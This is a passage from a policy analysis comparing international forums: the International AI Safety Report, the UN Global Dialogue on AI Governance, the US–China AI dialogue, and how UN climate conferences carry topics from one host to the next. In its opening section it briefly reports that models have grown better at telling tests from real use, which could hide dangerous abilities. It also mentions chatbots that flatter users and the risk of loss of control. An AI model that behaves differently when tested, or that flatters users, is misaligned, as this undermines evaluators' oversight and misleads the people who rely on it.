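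The secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the work, also stays the same when the summit's host changes. It is provided by the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Nine of the 14 people named come from the British institute, and the British Crown owns the report's copyright. The report is therefore well protected from changes by a new host, but it depends heavily on the British government, which hosted the Bletchley summit.

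Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. They give about seven pages to biological and chemical risks and eight to loss of control. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

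The 2026 edition is narrower than the January 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio explains that the report now concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, partly to avoid repeating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. It cites the Bletchley Declaration to support this choice.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the three forewords, titled "Enabling equitable access to AI for all". He ties AI safety to inclusion and calls for fair access to data and computing power, which were his summit's main themes. But he also highlights "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises extra safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. He uses the word "safety" seven times, including twice in the names of the report and the Bletchley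 summit, while the New Delhi declaration does not use it at all. In the UK's foreword, Narayan writes less about danger than Vaishnaw does and concentrates on trust, growth and the adoption of AI.

### Why the report kept its name and subject

| Body | Name changed | Outside its stated focus | Still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | February 2025 | bias, freedom of speech | weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
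| US centre | June 2025 and autumn 2026 | loss of control is not named, but appears in guidance from 2026 | weapons, cyberattacks |
| International network | December 2025 | no particular danger is named | methods for testing AI |
| Scientific report | no change between editions | bias, privacy, copyright, environment | weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

The British institute and the report ended up covering much the same subjects, although only the institute changed its name. Both dropped bias and kept biological weapons and loss of control. The report's scope therefore narrowed without a new name, and the institute continued to cover catastrophic risks after it was renamed.

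The report has remained stable largely because governments gave it a fixed subject and a named chair at Bletchley, and that chair still holds the job. No later host was responsible for choosing a new title or theme for it. The word "safety" was added to the report's title later, while the summits were moving away from the word.

The report can also be published without anyone's signature, whether or not the United States takes part, so Bengio's team had no reason to drop a word to win Washington over, as India may have done. Who writes it matters too, because a chair who takes loss of control seriously is unlikely to leave it out.

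The same freedom limits what the report can achieve. Governments can support it and write a friendly foreword without promising to act on anything in it, as India did in 2026.

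## The UN dialogue on AI governance and the US–China talks of 2026

Two new forums took shape in 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all 193 member states and has a detailed written mandate, while the US and China have described the purpose of their dialogue in a single sentence. The American title for the US–China dialogue refers to "super intelligence", a term researchers usually keep for AI far more capable than any human.

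### The UN mandate

The Global Dialogue's mandate is a resolution of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which governments adopted without a vote. They set up the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice. The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets, and to close digital divides between and within countries. The resolution lists seven themes:

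- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including skills and access to computing power
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight"
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

None of the seven themes explicitly mentions catastrophic risk, but loss of control would fit easily under safe AI or human oversight, so a government could raise it without stretching the mandate far. The government would find it harder to connect loss of control to development, which all seven themes are meant to serve.

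The resolution also limits the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, a limit that became stricter during the negotiations. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that promised the Dialogue. By 17 July, the draft applied the phrase to all the work of the Dialogue and its scientific panel. It is not clear which governments wanted the change.

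The limit excludes autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command. It probably does not exclude terrorists' use of a model to design a pathogen, since that is not a military purpose in the ordinary sense. But a reluctant government could still argue that weapons belong in another forum.

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary. Control of the agenda therefore changes every year, as it does at the AI summits, but the co-chairs work from a list that the whole membership has agreed. The Dialogue also has a joint secretariat, drawn from the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, whose heads appeared together at the opening ceremony (transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). It has to work within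 existing budgets, and none of the three specialises in weapons or epidemics.

### The first session, Geneva, July 2026

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, where Switzerland will hold the separate Geneva AI Summit in 2027. All 193 UN member states could attend, and the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, along with more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other sources give higher figures. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says all 193 member states took part. Even the co-chairs' count is nearly twice the number of countries that signed the New Delhi declaration.

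The United States sent working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The day before the session, the UN's own news service said the central question was whether AI could benefit everyone safely, fairly and without extreme harm (Kawamori, 2026, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). But the programme emphasised AI's benefits, with ministers speaking in a session called "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches" (eTrade for all, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

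The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had grouped the resolution's themes into four discussions: AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights together with human oversight. Catastrophic risk fit naturally into the discussion on safe AI, and some of it came up there. In the United Nations transcript of that discussion, its co-chair Rebecca Finlay recalls that Secretary-General António Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. That is close to the threshold plan that ministers made in Seoul and left unfinished in Paris. According to eTrade for all, panellists also said that safeguards often rest on little evidence and have to cover a system's whole life, not just its training.

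Very little of this reached the summary. The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. Participants agreed broadly on:

- AI's promise for development, if its opportunities are weighed against its risks
- the need to close divides in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children
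- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to organise it

The discussions on opportunities, divides and human rights each have a matching area of convergence, but the discussion on safe AI does not. The four areas do not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control or frontier systems, and the word "risks" appears only in the general phrase about weighing them. In Geneva, Guterres had named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to IISD. Of these, only capacity clearly became an area of convergence.

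The co-chairs may simply have reported what governments wanted. Before the session they held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some of the better evidence that states' interests decide an agenda, because the governments gave their priorities before the meeting and without a national host to please. It isn't conclusive, since the resolution had already defined the Dialogue as a forum about development, and that could have influenced who in each government answered and what they wrote.

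Some speakers in Geneva thought capacity and safety were only partly in competition. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the "least-discussed" AI divides. A country that cannot test a model or investigate an incident needs capacity-building before it can do much about severe risk. But governments can spend a capacity-building budget on data centres and training courses instead, and the four areas of convergence leave that choice open.

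### The scientific panel

The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They write an annual report that should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

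The panel's preliminary report covers severe risk in more depth than the co-chairs' areas of convergence do. Tanner and colleagues describe a finding that the software tasks AI agents can complete are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also argues that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The report covers risks including biosecurity, job losses, threats to personal autonomy and the mental health effects of chatbots that flatter their users. None of its seven subject areas is titled catastrophic risk, so readers have to look for that topic under security or reliability.

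The panel must present its report at every session of the Dialogue, so evidence about loss of control can reach the plenary each year even if the Dialogue's co-chairs choose other topics. The AI summits have no such rule. Governments decide what to do with the evidence. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its work.

### What passes to New York

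The second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, a task that no AI summit has given its successor. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

This task has an owner and a timetable, but the resolution leaves the priority areas open. If the co-chairs start from the Geneva summary, their initial list will omit severe risks. Several proposals could help add them. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) called for a negotiated roadmap that includes a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It overstates the Dialogue's mandate as building "a coherent governance architecture",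 since governments created only a forum for discussion. Guterres's common baselines would be an easier first step, although he can't negotiate on behalf of states.

The Dialogue may not last. Governments left its continuation, and the panel's, to the same review. In an anonymised discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants pointed out that the panel has a three-year term, while only one more meeting of the Dialogue is guaranteed. They also doubted that the UN would produce much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

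### Washington and Beijing announce a dialogue

Two months later, the two countries announced something similar. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on a channel for AI incidents at talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit. Those talks on AI were part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Finance and trade officials thus prepared a channel for what the American side saw as national security threats.

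The White House published the result late on 25 September 2026, and China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the two countries establish a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and agree to set up a channel for incidents. The main difference is the dialogue's name, which is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the White House version and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the State Council's.

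According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither the Chinese text nor the report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Urgent* (2026), uses the new term.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, both in the American name for the dialogue and in the new name of the American testing centre. A faulty chatbot could therefore cause an "SI incident". Although the dialogue's name refers to an extreme capability, it does not limit the talks to that capability or guarantee that the two sides will discuss systems that nobody could control.

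Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", though "AI incident" is a less clear term than "missile launch". It could mean a stolen model, a cyberattack by an agent that its developer no longer controls, or a false alarm, and the two governments may disagree about which of these they want to report to a rival.

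The two leaders also seem to differ on the danger of AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to a Manila Times report, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi, accepted a channel between the two governments but not the UN forum. He supported the talks but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

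### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not define it, so it is unclear whether they discussed an extreme capability or AI in general. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

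Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a second part of the statement, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

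One of these promises covers any military decision, while the other covers only major actions, which neither side has defined. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly in control of it. Several headlines nevertheless reported that humans would stay "in control" or "in charge".

According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This is broader than Bessent's version, because it is not confined to the military, and stronger, because it refers to control. But it is a principle and does not specify who must do what.

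Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement Bessent described was not in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The Shenzhen meeting may have been the next round of the dialogue, which was due in November. The governments do not appear to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a record of it.

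### What each forum can take up

| Place | UN Global Dialogue | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Absent: "AI Governance" names no danger | Unclear: "Super Intelligence" in the American text, "AI" in the Chinese |
| Mandate | Absent by name, though safe AI and human oversight leave room for it; military uses excluded | Absent by name: "risks and benefits" |
| Agenda | Partly present: one of four discussions was on safe AI, and the panel reports every year | Partly present: the leaders discussed human control, by their own accounts |
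| Agreed text | Absent: governments adopted no text in Geneva | Absent: no published text describes a danger |
| Follow-up task | Present for the panel's report; priorities for 2027 still open | Unclear: an incident channel with no published date or definition |

The UN Dialogue is limited to non-military AI, so it could not discuss the risk of an AI system escaping human control in a missile command, but Washington and Beijing could. Both forums could discuss a pathogen that a criminal group designed with a model. Only the UN forum gives a say to countries that would be harmed by such an incident but did not build the system.

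Two members may be enough for some purposes. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If the two agreed to limit the training or testing of the most capable systems, they could apply the limit to most of the relevant machines inside their own borders. They can also exchange information that no government would disclose in front of 3,000 people. However, a small forum based on the leaders' personal agreement is vulnerable if one of them loses interest. So far, the public has no text it can use to hold either side to what Bessent described.

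### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also promoting a third design, a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi took up the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its headquarters would probably also be in Shanghai, which would give it a permanent host.

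The name contains neither "safety" nor "governance". Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation and a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap". This resembles India's case for the New Delhi summit more than Britain's for Bletchley. However, a Chinese action plan released at the same conference includes security governance among eight areas of cooperation.

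China's official safety framework addresses the loss of control over AI, so the choice of name does not mean that Beijing ignores severe risks. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Their report, written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has a part on preventing major global risks and recommends a framework centred on the UN. It is a proposal by experts and companies, so it shows more about what people can publish in China than about what the government will do.

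Tanner and colleagues summarised a discussion whose participants were sceptical of the new organisation. They saw no Western members, few African members and no clear commitments, and thought it was closer to an exercise in "optics". They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of human-level AI. Even if those policymakers did, an organisation without the United States could not set common limits for the companies that build most of the leading models.

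## The UN climate conferences, where the treaty stays and the president changes

Governments have held only four AI summits, too few to show whether a subject can stay on the agenda through many changes of host. They have held 31 yearly UN climate conferences under a single treaty, each with a new president.

The treaty is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in 1992. Its objective, in Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system. No host can replace that objective, but Article 2 does not specify how much warming is dangerous or name the causes. Most of the convention's references to fossil fuels are requests that governments consider the countries whose economies depend on them. So the treaty ensures that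 governments discuss climate change every year without requiring them to discuss coal, oil and gas.

### Who writes the agenda

The Conference of the Parties (COP) meets every year, and its members are 197 countries and the EU. The UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) sets out how it works. The presidency normally rotates among five regional groups, and the group whose turn it is looks for a host among its members. If nobody offers an acceptable venue, the conference takes place in Bonn, where the secretariat is based.

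The secretariat drafts the provisional agenda "in agreement with the President". Under the rules it has to include, as appropriate:

- matters that arise from the treaty itself
- items that an earlier conference decided to include
- items that the last conference did not finish
- any item that a member proposes in time

A president stays in office until the next conference elects a successor, so the secretariat formally clears the draft agenda with last year's president, although in practice it also consults the new one. India could choose the seven themes of its AI summit, whereas a COP host inherits most of its programme. The president also gives up the right to speak for their own country during the session and remains "under the authority of the Conference".

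The agenda is provisional when the conference opens. Members can add, delete, defer or amend items before adopting it by consensus, so one determined objector can keep a new item off or delay the whole meeting. Presidents usually settle such disputes by moving the subject somewhere else. In 2025, at COP30 in Belém, members wanted four extra items: trade measures such as the EU's carbon border tax, climate finance, the gap between national plans and the 1.5°C goal, and the transparency of emissions data. The Brazilian presidency took all four out of the agenda and held its own consultations on them, "fairly skilfully it seemed", according to ECIU's *COP30*, an analysis by a British non-profit.

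The four subjects then came back through the cover decision. Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions* describes this as an overarching text that a presidency often adds to deal with political issues that have no proper place elsewhere. Trade gained the most. Developing countries had failed to get trade measures onto several earlier agendas, but the Belém cover decision created three yearly dialogues on them, according to the trade publication OGN. Some of those countries also asked for a recurring agenda item, presumably because the dialogues end in 2028.

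Under rule 16, an unfinished agenda item returns automatically the next year unless the members decide otherwise. No AI summit has a similar rule. It prevents a host from quietly dropping a subject at a COP, but the members can still put an item on the agenda and then agree not to discuss it, which they call holding it "in abeyance". They have done this for more than twenty years with a review of whether rich countries' original commitments are adequate.

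### Why the consensus rule holds

The conference has never adopted its rules of procedure. It applies them as a draft, except for rule 42, on voting. One version of rule 42 would allow decisions by a two-thirds majority as a last resort, and another would require consensus for nearly everything of substance. Oil exporters have long opposed majority voting. Without an agreed voting rule, members decide by consensus, including on the voting rule itself. The 1996 document invited them to settle the matter at their second session, but the rules were still a draft thirty years later.

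A possible way round this is the convention's rule that a three-quarters majority can amend the treaty if all efforts at consensus fail. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed using that power to introduce voting. But the members first have to take up the proposal, and *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that they held it in abeyance again on 9 November 2026. Even if adopted, an amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it.

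Consensus also has no exact definition, which leaves the president some discretion. At Cancún in 2010, the conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, declared the main decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection. A president can probably overrule one isolated country this way, but it would be much harder to overrule Saudi Arabia, which has allies, or the EU.

### The labels hosts add

Hosts cannot rename the conference, so they give it nicknames. The 2024 conference in Baku was the "finance COP", and Brazil's president called the one in Belém the "COP of truth". Egypt, Brazil and Türkiye all said theirs were about implementation. Türkiye's 2026 conference has also been called the "COP of the Future" (Down To Earth, *Türkiye outlines 'COP of the Future' vision with new partnership model*).

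The labels seem to have had little effect on what governments decided. The Baku conference concentrated on finance, but governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to set a new finance goal before 2025, so any country presiding that year would have faced the same deadline. Egypt's "implementation COP" is best known for creating something new, a fund for loss and damage. A nickname may still influence the side events and the press coverage. The title matters more at the AI summits because no treaty underlies them.

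### Loss and damage

"Loss and damage" means harm from climate change that countries cannot prevent or adapt to, such as land lost to the sea. In 1991, before the convention existed, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of small island states that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool for such losses. Rich countries resisted for three decades, mainly because they feared that paying would look like admitting legal liability for past emissions.

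Work on loss and damage advanced in small steps under many presidencies. Governments set up a body to study it in Warsaw in 2013 and gave it an article in the 2015 Paris Agreement, but they also decided that the article provides no basis for liability or compensation. In Glasgow in 2021, developing countries asked for a funding facility, but governments agreed only to a dialogue.

Funding for loss and damage reached the formal agenda at Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2022. Pakistan, which had just suffered disastrous floods, proposed the item as chair of the G77, the main group of developing countries. Governments argued over it until the conference opened, then accepted it on the understanding that it did not involve liability. Two weeks later they agreed to create a fund. The agenda item gave the subject its own negotiators, meetings and draft text, though it could not produce money by itself.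 Rich countries that had previously been able to avoid the subject now had to refuse in public, and in the last days the EU and then the United States dropped their opposition.

The same request had failed under a British presidency a year before, and the Egyptian host probably deserves some of the credit for the change. As an African government, it had good reason to want the item adopted, and it presided over the talks that led to the adoption. But the floods also happened between the two conferences, as did a much more united campaign by developing countries. Pakistan proposed the item, and because the secretariat has to list what members propose, a hostile host could not simply have left it off the draft.

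The host mattered less after that. Under the presidency of the United Arab Emirates in 2023, governments agreed on the first day how the fund would work, and donors soon pledged about $700 million, very little compared with the losses. The fund has a board and reports to the conference, so the subject now returns without anyone having to campaign for it. In 2026 the fund's first funding processes were among the presidency's priorities, according to IISD's *Türkiye and Australia outline presidency vision for COP 31*.

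### Fossil fuels, from Glasgow to Belém

Burning coal, oil and gas causes most of the warming that the treaty is meant to limit. Yet for a quarter of a century, the main COP decisions set targets for emissions without calling on governments to use less of any of these fuels.

At Glasgow in 2021, under the British presidency, governments called for a "phasedown" of coal power without carbon capture and a phase-out of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. The draft had called for a "phase-out" of coal as well, but India, with China's support, had the wording weakened in the final hours. In Egypt the next year, about 80 countries wanted to extend the wording to oil and gas, but the final text repeated the Glasgow language.

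The breakthrough came at the 2023 conference in Dubai under Sultan Al Jaber, the president whom campaigners had trusted least. He also headed the UAE's national oil company. An early draft from his team avoided any firm call to give up fossil fuels and met furious opposition. The secretary-general of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had urged its members to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels. All the parties eventually accepted a paragraph that called on them to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". Producers also gained something, because the next paragraph listed carbon capture among the technologies to accelerate.

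Later presidents could not get the call repeated. At Baku in 2024, Saudi Arabia and others resisted repeating it, and the main decisions left it out. At Belém, more than 80 countries backed a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, according to the American think tank C2ES, but the cover decision does not mention fossil fuels. The conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, announced that Brazil would prepare a roadmap itself. The following March, the UNFCCC (2026) described it as voluntary and the Brazilian presidency's own responsibility, so no other government had to accept it.

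The Global Observatory's *The Path to Transitioning away from Fossil Fuels after COP30* (2025) argued that the roadmap, though lower in status, could develop outside the formal talks and join them once it had gathered support, as other initiatives had. Colombia hosted a conference on the subject in April 2026, and the UN conference in Antalya that November was the first chance to bring it back into the formal talks.

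| Conference | Presidency | What governments adopted on fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | United Kingdom | phase down coal power without carbon capture; phase out inefficient subsidies |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Egypt | the Glasgow wording again |
| Dubai, 2023 | United Arab Emirates | transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems |
| Baku, 2024 | Azerbaijan | no restatement of the Dubai call |
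| Belém, 2025 | Brazil | no mention in the cover decision; a voluntary roadmap outside it |
| Antalya, 2026 | Türkiye, with Australia leading the negotiations | no cover decision |

### Two presidents at Antalya

Australia and Türkiye both wanted to host COP31, and neither would withdraw. Most of their regional group backed Australia, but the group had to decide by consensus, and without consensus the conference would have gone to Germany, according to The New Arab's *Australia and Turkey reach hosting deal over climate summit*. They agreed that Türkiye would host and hold the formal presidency, while the Australian climate minister, Chris Bowen, would be "President of Negotiations".

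Other countries had shared a conference before, but only out of necessity. Dialogue Earth points out that Fiji presided over one in Germany because it lacked the facilities, and Chile over one in Spain because of political unrest at home. In 2026 the two governments chose to separate the venue from the negotiations, so the conference should be a useful test of what a host can do without controlling the text.

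The two countries' roles were not fully separate. Under the UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025), Australia had "exclusive authority in relation to the negotiations", including the drafting of texts. But if the two countries disagreed, they had to keep consulting until they resolved the difference "to mutual satisfaction", so either could in effect hold up a decision. Bowen did not emphasise this condition. He said he would have "all the powers" to manage the talks and issue a cover decision, as quoted in Carbon Pulse's *COP30*, and his government promised "unprecedented influence" for Australia and the Pacific in the Prime Minister of Australia's *COP to be hosted by Türkiye with Australia leading negotiations*. In March, The Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026) already treated the division of roles as an open question.

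Bowen published a first draft of the cover decision on 16 November, earlier in the conference than usual, after his team had worked through 45 submissions made on behalf of more than 160 countries. In the UNFCCC's *Transcript of COP31 press conference with COP31 President of Negotiations* (2026), he said the draft would include ideas that some parties disliked, and that anything without consensus support would then be removed. Under a consensus rule, this seemingly neutral method favours parties that want a subject left out.

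A revised draft did not mention fossil fuels. MarineLink's *Saudi Arabia's Fossil Fuel Stance at Center of COP31 Collapse* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Saudi Arabia held to its position that the text must not mention fossil fuels and should promote carbon capture. The EU also hardened its position. Germany, small island states and others wrote to the presidency, with the backing of about 130 countries, insisting that any deal mention the transition away from fossil fuels. The last version, early on Sunday 22 November, still did not mention the transition. It did recall "in its entirety" the Dubai agreement from three years earlier, which does mention it, and set an aspiration to capture carbon on a scale of billions of tonnes by 2035, according to the campaigner Tony Goodfellow in *The COP We Need #7* (2026).

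*The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that the EU, the UK, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize objected. The president, Murat Kurum of Türkiye, saw that there was no agreement and offered no new text. The conference was the longest COP in history and the first since 2009 to end without an overall agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Sources still disagree about who caused the failure. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group of oil exporters, with Russia, blocked a coalition of more than 130 parties. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, blame the EU and say that groups representing over 100 developing countries did not support its demand. The conference has only 198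 members, so the two counts must overlap, probably because many governments backed one position while their negotiating group took another. Chatterjee and Kung rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the European Parliament's researchers work for an institution on one side of the dispute.

Under the treaty's standing procedures, governments still adopted binding decisions on other subjects, including climate finance, adaptation and support for workers in declining industries. Rule 16 carried over to 2027 the items they failed to agree on, including the programme for cutting emissions faster and the question of how the conference takes decisions. It did not carry over the fossil fuel wording. The Dubai decision still stands, but the cover decision was the presidency's own initiative, so a government that wants the wording repeated in 2027 will have to persuade a new president to draft another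 cover decision.

Dissatisfied countries could stop the text at the Antalya COP, but not at the Paris AI summit, where Britain and the United States disliked the statement and didn't sign it, and the other governments issued it anyway. A group of governments that wants a sentence on catastrophic risk in an AI declaration therefore has much less leverage over the host than it would at a COP.

### How much the host explains

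A host's economic interests are a poor guide to what its conference adopts. The United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Brazil all produce oil, but their conferences had different results. Dubai went furthest on fossil fuels, calling on countries to transition away from them. Azerbaijan's president told the Baku conference that oil and gas were a "gift of God", and that conference did not repeat the Dubai call. Brazil's presidency wanted a roadmap for the transition but could not get one into the decision.

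The UAE may even have been well placed because of its oil. It could ask its Gulf neighbours for a concession that they would have refused a European government, and it badly needed a result after a year of attacks on Al Jaber's job running the state oil company. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, and at least two other things made 2023 unusual. The Paris Agreement required governments to complete their first "global stocktake" of progress that year, so they had to adopt a text on what was going wrong. Two weeks before the conference, the United States and China had also agreed a joint climate statement that included replacing some fossil fuel power with renewables.

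By 2026 that last condition no longer held. Several negotiators told Reuters that Saudi Arabia was in a stronger position without active US engagement and the US–China coordination that had helped earlier deals. Saudi Arabia also had more reason to defend oil. CNA's *Saudi Arabia accused of playing spoiler after COP failure* (2026) links its stance to economic pressure from war and a forecast 3.3% fall in its GDP. The treaty and its mandate were the same as in Dubai, so this episode supports the view that interests decide the outcome.

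Baku fits that view less well. The Biden administration still represented the United States there, although Donald Trump had just won the election, and Saudi Arabia objected to naming fossil fuels, as it had in Dubai. The biggest changes from Dubai were the conference president and the business due that year, which was finance. This is the only comparison in which the great powers' interests stay roughly the same, and it cannot separate the effect of the host from that of the timetable.

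The presidency's conduct may have made some difference at Antalya. Delegates told Reuters that Saudi, Chinese and Russian officials often visited the presidency's offices on the last night while other groups struggled to get meetings. The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. Chatterjee and Kung report the opposite suspicion, that the presidency was consulting only rich countries, among developing ones. The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Backing coal and gas led to COP31 failure* blames both presiding governments for failing to steer a plan on fossil fuels through the talks. Goodfellow reports that, according to Ireland's climate minister, the presidencies rejected even a statement that some countries were already moving away from fossil fuels. If so, the drafters were choosing which side would have to reject the text. A different draft might only have made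 Saudi Arabia the objector instead of the EU, although Saudi Arabia had accepted stronger words in Dubai.

Planning between hosts did not preserve the wording either. According to IISD, Türkiye was working with Azerbaijan and Brazil in a "troika", a group of successive presidencies. Brazil had wanted the roadmap, but a troika coordinates presidents and cannot bind the treaty's other members.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the presidency across all the conferences, and it would be hard to do because each president serves once, with different issues and in different political circumstances. Researchers have compared cases instead. The best comparison is between Copenhagen in 2009, where a handful of countries refused a deal that a small group of leaders had drafted, and Cancún in 2010, where governments adopted much of the same substance. In his 2015 book on negotiation management,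 Kai Monheim attributes a good part of the difference to how the hosts ran the talks, since the Mexicans consulted far more widely than the Danes and kept no secret text. The countries' interests had not changed much in a year, though seeing the talks fail at Copenhagen probably made them easier to satisfy. Monheim's explanation fits what Walker and Biedenkopf found about trust in the chair. There is much less evidence that a president can put a subject into the text, or keep it out, against the wishes of a major group.

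### The Montreal Protocol outgrows its title

A fixed treaty could also be a problem if its title excluded risks that nobody had foreseen. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987) has a very narrow title. Governments used it to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

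In October 2016, in Kigali, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to control HFCs as well. Under the Kigali Amendment, most countries will cut their production and use of these gases by 80% or more by the late 2040s. Scientists estimate that this could avoid up to about 0.4°C of warming by 2100. Governments took this step, one of their largest against climate change, under a treaty made to protect the ozone layer.

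The protocol's title did delay controls on HFCs, which Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed in 2009. India, China and several Gulf states objected that the protocol did not cover gases harmless to the ozone layer and that HFCs belonged in the climate talks. For years they blocked formal negotiations. Britain would later use a similar approach when it sent bias and misinformation to other AI forums. Supporters of the controls answered that the HFC problem existed only because the protocol had pushed industry towards these gases, so the governments that had caused it should fix it under the same protocol.

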